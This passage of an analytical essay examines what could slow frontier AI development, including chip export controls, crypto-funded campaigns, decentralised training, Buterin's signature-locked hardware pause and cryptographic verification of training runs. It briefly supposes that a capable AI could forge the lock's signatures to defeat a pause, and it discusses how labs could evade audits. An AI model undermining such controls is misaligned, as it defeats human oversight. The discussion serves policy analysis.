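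We can test the first claim with simple arithmetic. Suppose training compute grows fivefold each year and better algorithms multiply its effect threefold each year. After two years, effective compute would be (5 × 3)² = 225 times as large. If compute stopped growing, algorithms alone would take about 4.9 years to produce the same gain, because 3 to the power of 4.9 is about 225. If algorithms instead improved sixfold a year, the two-year gain would be 900-fold, and algorithms alone would take about 3.8 years to match it.

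In general, if compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithms improve by a factor a, algorithms alone need

2 × (1 + ln g / ln a) years

to match two years of combined progress. This gives exactly four years when g and a are equal. Buterin's claim therefore amounts to saying that algorithms improve about as fast as compute grows, and his "probably sooner" requires them to improve faster. With fourfold growth in the compute of the largest training runs, the rate that Genewein and colleagues give, his four years also fall between the two estimates for algorithms:

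| | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute would have grown 4-fold a year | 4.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Compute would have grown 5-fold a year | 4.9 years | 3.8 years |

The calculation assumes that labs keep the same chips and devote the same share of them to training. They could instead put newer chips in existing buildings. If this raised compute by 50% a year, the 4.9 years would shrink to 3.6. The calculation also assumes that a given amount of effective compute yields the same capability, whether it comes from more chips or better methods.

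The main objection is that researchers also need compute to improve algorithms, since some methods that look promising in a small model fail in a large one. If freezing compute halved the speed of algorithmic progress, the 4.9 years would become 9.9 and the 3.8 would become 7.6. AI systems that help with research might offset some of the slowdown by choosing experiments better, but they need chips too. Buterin's estimate of four years is therefore plausible only if researchers can keep up their pace without more compute for experiments. Otherwise, a freeze would delay AI by much longer.

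Whether that weakens his case depends on why someone supports a slowdown. Buterin argues that people need not fear a delay because it would be short, but those who want many years for safety research would prefer him to be wrong about algorithms. His second point also needs qualifying, because defenders use AI to find software flaws and design vaccines, and slower AI would slow some of their work. Since 2023 he has argued for d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. A general slowdown in compute does not by itself ensure that order.

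On the original figures, a complete freeze would cut the pace to between 41% and 53% of the trend, a far larger effect than any lab's pause in 2026. But voters have not brought about anything close to a freeze. Rystad Energy considers a 4% shortfall possible for 2029. If that made every training run 4% smaller, the labs would lose only about five days of progress at a combined growth rate of 15-fold a year.

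### Export controls on chips

The United States has withheld chips from Chinese labs since October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It has revised the details several times. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, and then let sales resume that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

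Chinese developers have acknowledged that a lack of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In November 2026, five months after Anthropic first released Claude Fable, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that no open-weights model had yet reached its class. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese. American labs were already ahead in 2022 and had more money, so these gaps do not directly measure what the controls achieved. The controls may explain a few months of the gap, but nobody can observe how Chinese labs would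 have done without them.

Smuggling has weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Mowshowitz repeats a more recent and so far unproven allegation that one group of companies smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 a chip, each billion dollars would buy about 33,000 chips. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries.

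Domestic production has replaced only part of what China cannot buy. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the computing power Huawei produced in 2025 was about 5% of Nvidia's. These estimates are more than a year old, and Chinese factories have had time to expand. But they suggest that smuggled chips once provided computing power comparable to Huawei's own production, since a banned Nvidia chip was usually more powerful than a Huawei chip.

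US export controls on chips have affected access to an important input for four years, longer than any other measure considered here. But they mostly slow companies behind the frontier, because the leading companies are American. They may speed up frontier development slightly, because chip factories cannot meet all the demand, and American labs face less competition for the supply when Nvidia can't sell to China. A wider lead over China could in principle allow those labs to be more careful, but they are also racing each other.

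A government that wanted to slow every frontier lab could use the same supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. No government has yet used either company to slow every frontier lab, and both companies earn more when the labs expand. Buterin has suggested an emergency limit on computing hardware, which would need this kind of control over the supply chain.

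### Investors, lenders and customers

No frontier lab is known to have stopped a training run because an investor, lender or customer demanded it. The evidence of pressure in the other direction is clearer. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors including Microsoft pushed for his return, and he was back within five days. The dispute was about who should run the company and not directly about the pace of development, but it showed how hard it is for a board to defy a lab's investors.

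The sums have grown since then. Anthropic has signalled that it could spend up to $895.4 billion on computing power in the coming years, according to Hindustan Times. A lab must pay much of what it has agreed to whether or not it releases a better model. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the companies cannot slow down under such commitments, partly because nobody can take back what they have already built.

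A short pause in training might briefly raise a lab's revenue, because the lab can use the idle chips to serve paying customers. If it delays a release instead, it keeps paying for research but has nothing new to sell. Shareholders who care about the next few quarters may therefore object more to a release delay, even though a training pause does more to slow AI. Over a year or longer, a training pause would hurt shareholders too, because customers would leave for rivals' better models.

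Lenders and bondholders can slow construction without meaning to. Before the November elections, investors sold bonds tied to CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, because they feared higher interest rates and the sector's debts. CoreWeave's shares fell nearly 10% the day after the vote. Davis and Olson report that Oracle took steps to protect itself from the cost of delays to Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico held up by local opposition, permits and power supply. If lenders start charging more for such risks, a local campaign could raise the cost of data centres well outside its own county. But developers have signed $1 trillion in leases for the current expansion, so lenders had not broadly pulled back by the end of October.

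Restrictions on building data centres can also benefit the owners of existing ones. National Law Review expects data centres that already have power and permits to charge higher rents because they face less new competition. Labs that rent would then get less compute for their money, which would give an advantage to labs that own their sites. If high rents drove a lab out of the race, that might slow AI development more than the lack of new buildings would. In Gan's scenario, the takeoff takes ten months longer with two labs than with three.

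Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave many more people a stake in its growth. The shares are worth more if revenue rises quickly, so most buyers have reason to favour speed. But they may have little direct control. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated mission against profit, and before the listing a trust with no financial stake had the right to elect most of the board. Shareholders who dislike a pause can still sell, which makes it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

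Listing also obliges a company to describe its risks. In a filing the month before the election, Anthropic warned investors that moratoriums could delay or prevent the construction of facilities it needs, so campaigners learned from the company that data centres are a weak point. Shareholders can sue if a company hides a serious danger and its share price later collapses. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to disclose dangers in its models, though not necessarily to train them more slowly.

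## What have blockchain communities done to the pace so far?

Anthropic got most of its early funding from the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. A cryptocurrency is digital money that runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers copy and check so that users don't have to trust a single bookkeeper. Blockchain communities include the developers who write blockchain software, the foundations that pay some of them, token holders, investors, and miners, who run computers that add entries to the record and earn new coins for it. These groups have no common policy on AI. Buterin favours building data centres more slowly, while Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large crypto holdings, has backed campaigns against AI regulation.

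### Two crypto fortunes

In August 2020 the anonymous creator of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu gave Buterin half of all the coins. Fortune (2021) reports that the creator expected the coin to survive as long as Buterin did not sell. In May 2021 Buterin started giving the coins away. The price fell 33% after he donated some to a COVID-19 relief fund in India, so nobody could expect to sell a large block at the listed price.

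Another block of Buterin's coins went to the Future of Life Institute, which valued it at $665.8 million (Bordelon, 2024, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*). The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show that the institute lost $123.6 million on asset sales that year. It had owned only $2.4 million before the gift, so nearly all of the loss probably came from selling the coins. If so, the institute sold them for about $540 million.

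Much of that money soon left the institute's books. The Future of Life Institute's accounts show that in 2022 it lost another $150.8 million on investments and recorded $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations. Few of those grants can have paid for campaigning, because the institute told Bordelon that it had moved the "vast majority" of the gift to a donor-advised fund (a charitable account that pays out grants later) and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets.

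The gift still transformed the Future of Life Institute, which spent $469,000 in 2020, $17.4 million in 2024 and $46.2 million in 2025. The 2025 total included $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach, according to the institute's *Finances*. The institute describes the gift as unconditional and says that Buterin has no role in its decisions. It spent about $80 million from 2023 to 2025, or 12% of what the coins were worth on paper, although the donor-advised fund may have paid for other work.

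Buterin's gift has paid for many people to argue for a slowdown, but there is no good evidence yet that it has slowed AI development. The institute's 2023 letter changed no known training decision, and an open letter costs little to publish, so the money mattered more for lasting work such as lobbying. Bordelon credits the institute's lobbyists with helping to put rules on general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act, but those rules do little to restrict training. The institute spent only $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023.

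Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the crypto exchange FTX, invested $500 million from his companies in Anthropic in April 2022, about 71% of the $704 million the company had raised by then. His shares had no voting rights, so they gave him no control over training. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers.

The administrators of the bankrupt exchange sold the stake, about 8% of Anthropic, in 2024. They received $884 million for roughly two-thirds of it in March and $452 million for the rest by June. The money went to the exchange's estate, not to Anthropic, so the sale did not change the company's research budget.

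The original investment passes the first of the four tests because it gave a future frontier lab capital before the lab had a product to sell. It is harder to tell whether the investment passes the fourth. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money and that venture capitalists would have invested instead. Google did invest about $300 million within a year, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion in 2023. But most of this interest followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and few investors were offering half a billion dollars to a lab without products before then.

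FTX's money probably brought some of Anthropic's work forward by months. The effect would have been larger if Anthropic had needed the money to become a leading lab, but Tallinn's argument makes it unlikely that Anthropic depended so heavily on one investor.

Some crypto fortunes went to both sides. Bankman-Fried also funded AI safety research through the Future Fund, a charity whose staff resigned when FTX collapsed. Tallinn says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and the amount he can give depends partly on crypto prices. A rise in those prices could therefore increase funding both for AI labs and for campaigns to slow them.

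### The election fund that AI companies copied

Crypto companies have spent far more on American elections than the Future of Life Institute has spent on lobbying. Their main fund, Fairshake, is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. According to Maio's *The Shell Game*, a commentary hostile to OpenAI, Fairshake raised roughly $193 million for the 2024 elections, with major contributions from the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz.

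Fairshake spent $10 million opposing Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, according to Fortune (2025). The journalist Molly White reports that crypto committees spent $40 million supporting the Republican who defeated Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a prominent critic of the industry. She credits the industry's spending with helping elect at least six new pro-crypto senators.

In August 2025, AI investors announced a network called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* describes it as modelled on Fairshake. Josh Vlasto, one of the new network's leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake. Leading the Future's donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

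Public First, a rival network, supports candidates who want stricter AI rules. It had raised $80 million by the summer of 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The results below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

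| Fund | What it wants | Spending on the 2026 elections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Favourable rules for crypto | $166 million | Spent $64 million against Brown, who won |
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation of AI | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races undecided when NDTV Profit reported |
| Public First | Stricter regulation of AI | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates elected |

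Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time, compared with 59% for Public First's, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. Close contests are better evidence of how much spending affects results. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Brown lost in 2024 and won in 2026, although crypto donors spent more against him the second time. The national swing to the Democrats probably explains much of that reversal.

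Brown had also campaigned on voters' unease about data centres, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Fairshake opposed him because of his record on crypto, but if it had succeeded, it would also have kept a critic of data centres out of the Senate.

So far none of this spending has changed what a lab can train. Congress has neither limited frontier AI nor stopped the states from regulating it. The funds may have discouraged legislators who watched Bores lose from proposing stricter laws, but nobody can count the bills that were never written. The spending can also backfire. Public First raised $20 million in ten days around the end of June, and its organisers told Axios that donors were reacting to the industry's attacks on candidates who favour regulation. Voters also elected the architects of state AI laws in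 California and Colorado to the House.

Crypto has given AI investors a political method and some experienced staff, which they are using to protect their freedom to build. This has not yet measurably sped up AI development. It could if the funds helped pass a federal law that stopped states from making safety a condition of training.

### From mining coins to hosting AI

Miners have affected frontier AI more directly, because they control electricity and sites. Bitcoin mines and AI data centres both need land, cheap power and a large grid connection. Bitcoin mining chips can perform only one kind of calculation, so an owner who converts a mine for AI has to replace them, and also install better cooling, backup power and faster network links. But a converted site may open years before a new one that has to wait for a grid connection.

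CoreWeave was early to switch from mining cryptocurrency to renting out computing power. Three commodities traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto and mined Ethereum's currency with graphics processors, chips that can also train AI. After crypto prices crashed, they began renting out the chips for other work, and they renamed the company in 2019. In September 2022, Ethereum's developers replaced mining with a system in which token holders put up deposits for the right to add entries to the blockchain. This left many graphics processors idle two months before ChatGPT appeared. By September 2025, OpenAI had agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion for computing power.

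Other companies followed on a larger scale. At least seven that had mined cryptocurrency or hosted miners announced major AI contracts by the end of 2025. The capacities here are the power available to the computers, excluding power for cooling.

| Company | Customer | Capacity | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | about 590 MW | $10.2 billion over 12 years |
| Galaxy Digital | CoreWeave | 526 MW | over $1 billion a year for 15 years |
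| Applied Digital | CoreWeave | 400 MW | $11 billion over about 15 years |
| TeraWulf | Fluidstack, with Google's financial backing | about 360 MW | $6.7 billion over 10 years |
| Cipher Mining | Amazon | 300 MW | $5.5 billion over 15 years |
| Hut 8 | Fluidstack, for Anthropic | 245 MW | $7 billion over 15 years |
| IREN | Microsoft | 200 MW | $9.7 billion over 5 years, including chips |

These contracts add up to about 2.6 gigawatts, though some of the buildings were unfinished when the owners signed. Local bans had delayed 2.3 gigawatts by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so crypto companies have promised the AI industry slightly more capacity than hundreds of local campaigns have delayed. The contracted 2.6 gigawatts is also about 7% of what developers expect to bring online in 2027.

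If the converted sites gave labs 10% more compute for training than they would otherwise have had, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the labs would be about 13 days ahead. With 20% more, they would be about 25 days ahead. The true gain is probably smaller, because the sites also serve ordinary customers and the labs would have found some of the power elsewhere, for example by installing gas turbines.

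Miners also competed with AI for resources before they switched. Their demand for graphics processors raised prices in 2017 and 2021, which made research more expensive for universities and small companies. Frontier labs mostly bought a different class of chip, so this hardly slowed them. Mines that still produce Bitcoin use electricity that a lab might want, but their owners can sell or lease the sites whenever AI pays better.

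Unless local rules also cover a change of use, campaigns against new data centres make converting existing sites more attractive, because they raise the value of sites that already have power. A campaigner who wants to slow AI through planning law would therefore need limits on conversions as well as construction.

### Training a model over the internet

Some blockchain developers want to replace large data centres with decentralised training, in which separate owners use their machines to train one model together over the internet. Normally the chips in a training run must exchange results after every step, many times a minute, which requires extremely fast connections. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that lets each group of chips train separately for about 500 steps before sharing its changes, which cuts communication roughly 500-fold.

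A blockchain can add payment and a way to check work from strangers. Each participant downloads the current model, trains it on some data and uploads a compressed version of the changes. Other participants, called validators, test whether those changes improve the model's predictions, and the network pays tokens based on the results. It then combines the useful changes into a new shared model, and the cycle starts again. Validators are needed because a stranger might upload random numbers to collect the payment, or deliberately damage the model.

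Frances reports that AI tokens had a market value of $18.9 billion in November 2026. That category also covers networks that sell computing power or run AI agents, and the figure reflects the price of the tokens, not money available for training. Decentralised training runs have been much smaller than those of the frontier labs. The amount of computation in a training run is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (here, pieces of text, not coins). The estimates below for the two decentralised runs use this formula.

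| Model | Who trained it | Calculations in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | about 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Volunteers on three continents, led by Prime Intellect | about 6 × 10²² |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Participants paid through the Bittensor blockchain | about 5 × 10²³ |

Covenant-72B, which its developers presented in March 2026, was among the largest decentralised training runs at the time. It used somewhat more compute than GPT-3 did six years earlier, but only about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Decentralised training has therefore had no measurable effect on the pace of frontier development.

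Decentralised training could still matter later if it grows quickly. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralised runs would close a thousandfold gap in about five years. But the long-term rate looks impressive because the early runs were tiny. Between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, released 16 months apart, compute grew about eightfold, or a little less than fivefold a year. At that rate, decentralised runs would never catch up with a frontier that kept growing fivefold a year.

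During a pause, frontier training compute would stop growing. Decentralised runs would then match it in about 2.3 years if their compute grew 20-fold a year, and in about 4.5 years at the slower rate. Better algorithms would shorten both times.

Governments could easily learn about such a run, because a network that pays strangers has to advertise for them, but stopping it would be harder. The participants might live in dozens of countries, and if some of them left, the others could continue from the latest shared copy of the model. It might also be unclear who would have to comply with a law that requires "the developer" to halt.

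Participants in decentralised training still need chips. Covenant-72B ran mostly on powerful data-centre processors rather than home computers, and a decentralised run as large as a frontier lab's would need at least as many of them as the lab does. Rules that count only the chips in one building would not work, but governments could prevent most of the growth of decentralised training, without finding every participant, by controlling the sale of these chips or making cloud companies check what their customers are training.

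That weakness may matter more with the labs, which already own the chips. A company limited to 25 megawatts per site could in principle link 40 sites into a one-gigawatt training system, though training would be slower and less efficient. An agreement to pause would therefore have to limit the total compute in a run, wherever the machines are. Volunteers and token networks are a smaller threat to a short pause. Even if they kept growing 20-fold a year, their largest run twelve months into a pause would still use about 50 times less compute than the labs' largest runs before it.

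## Could blockchain tools help to slow AI or verify a pause?

An agreement to pause AI training needs a way to catch a lab that breaks it and a way to stop or punish that lab. Vitalik Buterin has proposed using cryptography for both. His proposals have become more restrictive since 2023.

### How Buterin's view changed

In November 2023 Buterin published *My techno-optimism*, a reply to Marc Andreessen's manifesto calling for faster technological progress. Buterin took seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but he was "very uneasy" about slowing technology because medicine, sanitation and other advances had saved so many lives.

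Buterin's answer was d/acc, or defensive acceleration. He wanted to speed up protective technologies, including vaccines, air filters that stop viruses, software that is hard to hack, and tools that help people recognise false claims. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic, because he did not want people to depend on a powerful protector that might later turn on them.

The essay set no specific limit on AI, but Buterin reported nine small online polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group control it for that long. Most respondents in each poll preferred delay, by at least two to one in seven of the nine. His followers are not a representative sample, but he wondered from the results whether a ban on the most advanced research might be more popular than licences that left a few groups in control of AI.

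Critics in AI safety replied that defensive technologies could take decades, while superintelligence might be only six years away. Buterin found this the most convincing objection, so in *d/acc* (2025) he considered what he would support if very dangerous AI might arrive within about five years. His first choice was legal liability, which would let victims sue the people who used, supplied or developed a harmful AI. If that was not enough, he wanted the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years.

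In December 2025 Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres. Buterin saw the slowdown as a point in the proposal's favour, but noted that companies might easily get round a moratorium. He thought building a "pause button" for a critical moment would be more useful. By November 2026 he was also defending local opposition to data centres.

His February 2026 programme for Ethereum and AI had less to do with the pace of development. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a plan in which people would run AI models privately on their own machines and use cryptographic proofs to check how models behaved. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, could pay each other, post security deposits and settle disputes on Ethereum. None of this would slow frontier training, and easier payments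 might increase demand for AI agents.

Buterin has also proposed that governments and companies agree in advance on triggers for a temporary halt, according to *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, an article on the Israeli news site Srugim. The triggers could include a pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, or signs that people were losing control of AI. Someone who expects none of these things might accept the agreement because it would restrict them only if they were wrong. But the signatories would still have to agree on whether a trigger had occurred, which is much harder for "losing control" than for unemployment.

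Vitalik Buterin's most recent essay, a December 2026 reply to Scott Alexander, combines open models, shared defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

### How the hardware limit would work

The limit that Buterin proposed in January 2025 would work in four steps:

1. Manufacturers add a secure chip to industrial AI processors, but not to consumer devices.
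2. Each week, three major international bodies sign a message that lets the processors run for another week. At least one of the bodies has no military ties.
3. The secure chip checks for all three signatures, and the processor stops if any is missing.
4. In an emergency, the bodies stop signing until the world is better prepared.

The message contains no serial number, so if it lets one chip run, it lets them all run. The three bodies could not stop one country's chips and spare another's, or exempt an army. They might still try to send the message secretly to a favoured user, so Buterin suggests that the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them.

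Requiring all three signatures makes a pause hard to break, because a government would have to pressure or hack all three bodies to keep its chips running. But any one of them could shut down the world's AI processors by mistake. If each had a 1% chance a year of missing a signature through a technical fault, the chance of an accidental shutdown would be about 3% a year.

Governments would also have to act long before the emergency, because chips sold before they acted would lack the lock. Spending and hardware figures from Genewein and colleagues imply that the world's stock of AI compute grows 3.75-fold a year. At that rate, if every new industrial chip had the lock, locked chips would make up 73% of the stock after one year, 90% after about 21 months and 99% after three and a half years.

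A 90% cut in the world's compute might not make the largest training run 90% smaller. A single run uses only a small part of the world's AI chips, so the owners of chips that were still unlocked could pool them. Better algorithms would also gradually make up for the missing chips. If algorithms improved threefold a year, labs would need 2.1 years to offset a tenfold cut in compute and 4.2 years to offset a hundredfold cut, or longer if a lack of chips slowed their experiments. Buterin calls the limit a stopgap, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do now.

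The lock would have to stay secure for as long as the chips were in use. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Experts in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) also say there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

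However, the National Security Agency warned the same day that the algorithms in hardware security components may be difficult to update, so owners might have to replace the hardware. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the warning. Anyone who could forge all three signatures could keep locked chips running through a pause. If a very capable AI discovered how to forge them, the lock might fail when governments needed it.

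No state or lab is known to have agreed to the limit, so it has not yet affected the pace of AI. One critic called it naive to expect such a pause without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. His reply is a fair answer to someone with a rival plan, but it doesn't explain why the United States or China would let outside bodies shut down its most valuable computers.

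### What a lab could prove about its training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, someone with a digital passport could prove that they are a citizen of a country without revealing who they are. A lab could prove to an inspector that it had trained a model with a particular program for a stated number of steps, while keeping the model and its data secret.

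The lab would save copies of the model during training and publish a hash of each one, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing the file changes the code, so the lab could not later substitute a different model. The lab would then prove that running the declared program on one saved copy produces the next.

These proofs are still far too slow for frontier models. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system that proves how a neural network was trained. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. A modern graphics processor can do that step in well under a second. Covenant-72B, the decentralised model described earlier, has 7,200 times as many parameters, and its training run was still much smaller than a frontier one. Even *Accountable AI and d/acc*, a post by Polyhedra,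 a company that develops such proofs, calls cryptographic tools for accountable AI "largely theoretical" because they lack the necessary scale and speed.

An inspector could instead repeat a random sample of the training steps. Suppose a run has a million steps and 1% of them break the declared rules. If the inspector repeats 500 steps chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 99.3% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). This adds 0.05% to the computing used for the run. If a zero-knowledge proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the step it proved, proving the same 500 steps would add 50%. However, to repeat the steps, the inspector has to use the lab's model and data, probably in a secure room at the lab.

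A third method uses secure chips, which can sign a record of which program they ran with a secret key stored on the chip. The inspector then has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical protection. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a lab has in its own data centre.

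Public ledgers are useful for storing the hashes and signed records, because a lab cannot quietly change them afterwards.

| Tool | What an inspector can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A declared run followed the declared program | Far too slow for a frontier run |
| Repeating sampled steps | The same, with high probability | The inspector sees the model and data |
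| Secure chip | Which program a particular chip ran | The owner may be able to extract the key |
| Public ledger | What the lab declared, and when | The declaration may be false |

None of these tools can find an undeclared data centre. A lab could prove what it did at one site while training a banned model at another. To show that no other training run took place, inspectors would need a complete list of the world's AI chips and records of what each one had done. Cryptography could help them check the records, but it couldn't help them find a chip missing from the list.

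Plan A, a proposed deal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, is meant to build such a list. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and submit to inspections. Either country could eventually halt the chips. He compares these rules to those for prescription drugs such as Xanax, and guesses that they would raise chip prices by a few percent. Buterin's limit would need similar inspections at chip factories, since a manufacturer could otherwise leave out the lock.

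### A pledge with money behind it

Suppose three labs promise not to start a training run above an agreed size for six months. They could back the promise with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules:

1. Each lab deposits $3 billion. If any lab misses the deadline, the contract returns the money and nobody is bound.
2. Once all three have paid, the pledge begins and no lab can withdraw its deposit.
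3. If an agreed auditor signs a report that Lab B has started a banned run, the contract sends B's deposit to a charity.
4. After six months, the contract returns the remaining deposits.

With the first step, no lab has to stop before its rivals have committed. The contract can then take Lab B's money without a lawsuit. But it relies on the auditor to find the banned run and report it truthfully, and it cannot stop a lab that is willing to lose $3 billion.

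Like the penalties in the two-lab race, the deposit must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught. If cheating is worth $1 billion to Lab B and the auditor catches half of all violations, the deposit must exceed $2 billion.

Auditors can also accuse an honest lab by mistake. If G is the gain from cheating, p the chance of catching a cheat and f the chance of falsely accusing an honest lab, the deposit D must satisfy

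D > G / (p − f)

Suppose a lab would gain $1 billion by cheating and would have a 50% chance of being caught, while an honest lab would have a 5% chance of being falsely accused. The deposit must then exceed $2.2 billion to deter cheating. With a $3 billion deposit, an honest lab would lose $150 million on average through false accusations. Borrowing the deposit for six months at 5% annual interest would cost it another $75 million. A lab might refuse to join because of these costs.

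The contract becomes impractical if cheating is worth much more. On the same assumptions, a six-month lead worth $50 billion would require a deposit of more than $111 billion.

The choice of auditor and recipient matters too. If Lab B's rivals received its deposit, they would profit from a false report. Lab B could also offer the auditor almost $3 billion to stay silent. If two of three auditors had to sign a report, anyone who wanted a false report or silence would have to bribe two auditors instead of one.

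The labs would also have to choose a currency. If they used ether, Ethereum's own currency, the deposit could lose much of its value during the pledge. Ether fell nearly 16% in 24 hours in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes. Tokens tied to the dollar are more stable, but the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them, and a government could order a freeze. A bank could hold the deposits of three American labs just as well. A blockchain would help more with an agreement between American and Chinese labs, which may not trust each other's banks and courts.

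### Verdon's case for acceleration

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI chip company Extropic, opposes slowing AI. He helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and debated Buterin in 2026. He argues from thermodynamics that living things and civilisations grow by finding ways to use more energy, and that a society that holds back will lose ground to others that don't. He also fears that restrictions would leave powerful AI under the control of a few governments and companies, and would rather give it to as many people as possible.

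Buterin shares the fear of concentrated power but doubts that acceleration would prevent it. In *My techno-optimism* he warns that the strongest AI might pull far ahead of the others by improving itself. His experience with Ethereum also made him doubt that competition stays balanced without deliberate effort. More than 70% of the network once ran on a single program, which made everybody depend on its developers. The share fell below 45% only because people in the community worked to reduce it.

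He also objects that e/acc pays too little attention to which technologies people accelerate. In February 2026 he wrote that his approach was about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration", according to Coinspeaker. This is a good reply to the argument from thermodynamics, because even if societies that use more energy tend to win, people wouldn't necessarily be safe or free in them.

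A stronger argument for Verdon's side is that delay can do great harm, which Buterin accepts. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Even if advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would save lives on average if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, counting only people alive today. An accelerationist can reply that the delay would not reduce the risk, because less careful developers would use the time to catch up. Buterin intends his hardware limit to prevent this by stopping everyone at once.

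### Open models and shared defences

In his December 2026 essay, Buterin calls for developers to publish model weights so that people everywhere can use AI to defend themselves and closed labs have less of an advantage. He rejects the idea that safety should depend on one careful lab winning the race. He also argues against treating all open-weights labs, in China and elsewhere, as the same.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a similar case in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*. He argues that broad access lets people use AI to make their own websites more secure, and that competition between labs makes a monopoly less likely. He would reconsider if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. People who want a pause often believe this, so much of their disagreement with him is about how dangerous a single model could become.

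Attackers can use open models too. Even if a developer trains its model to refuse hacking requests, anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it to comply, as Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. Defenders with early access to closed models could use those six months to find and fix software flaws. But six months is much too short to improve ventilation in most of the world's buildings to protect against an artificial virus.

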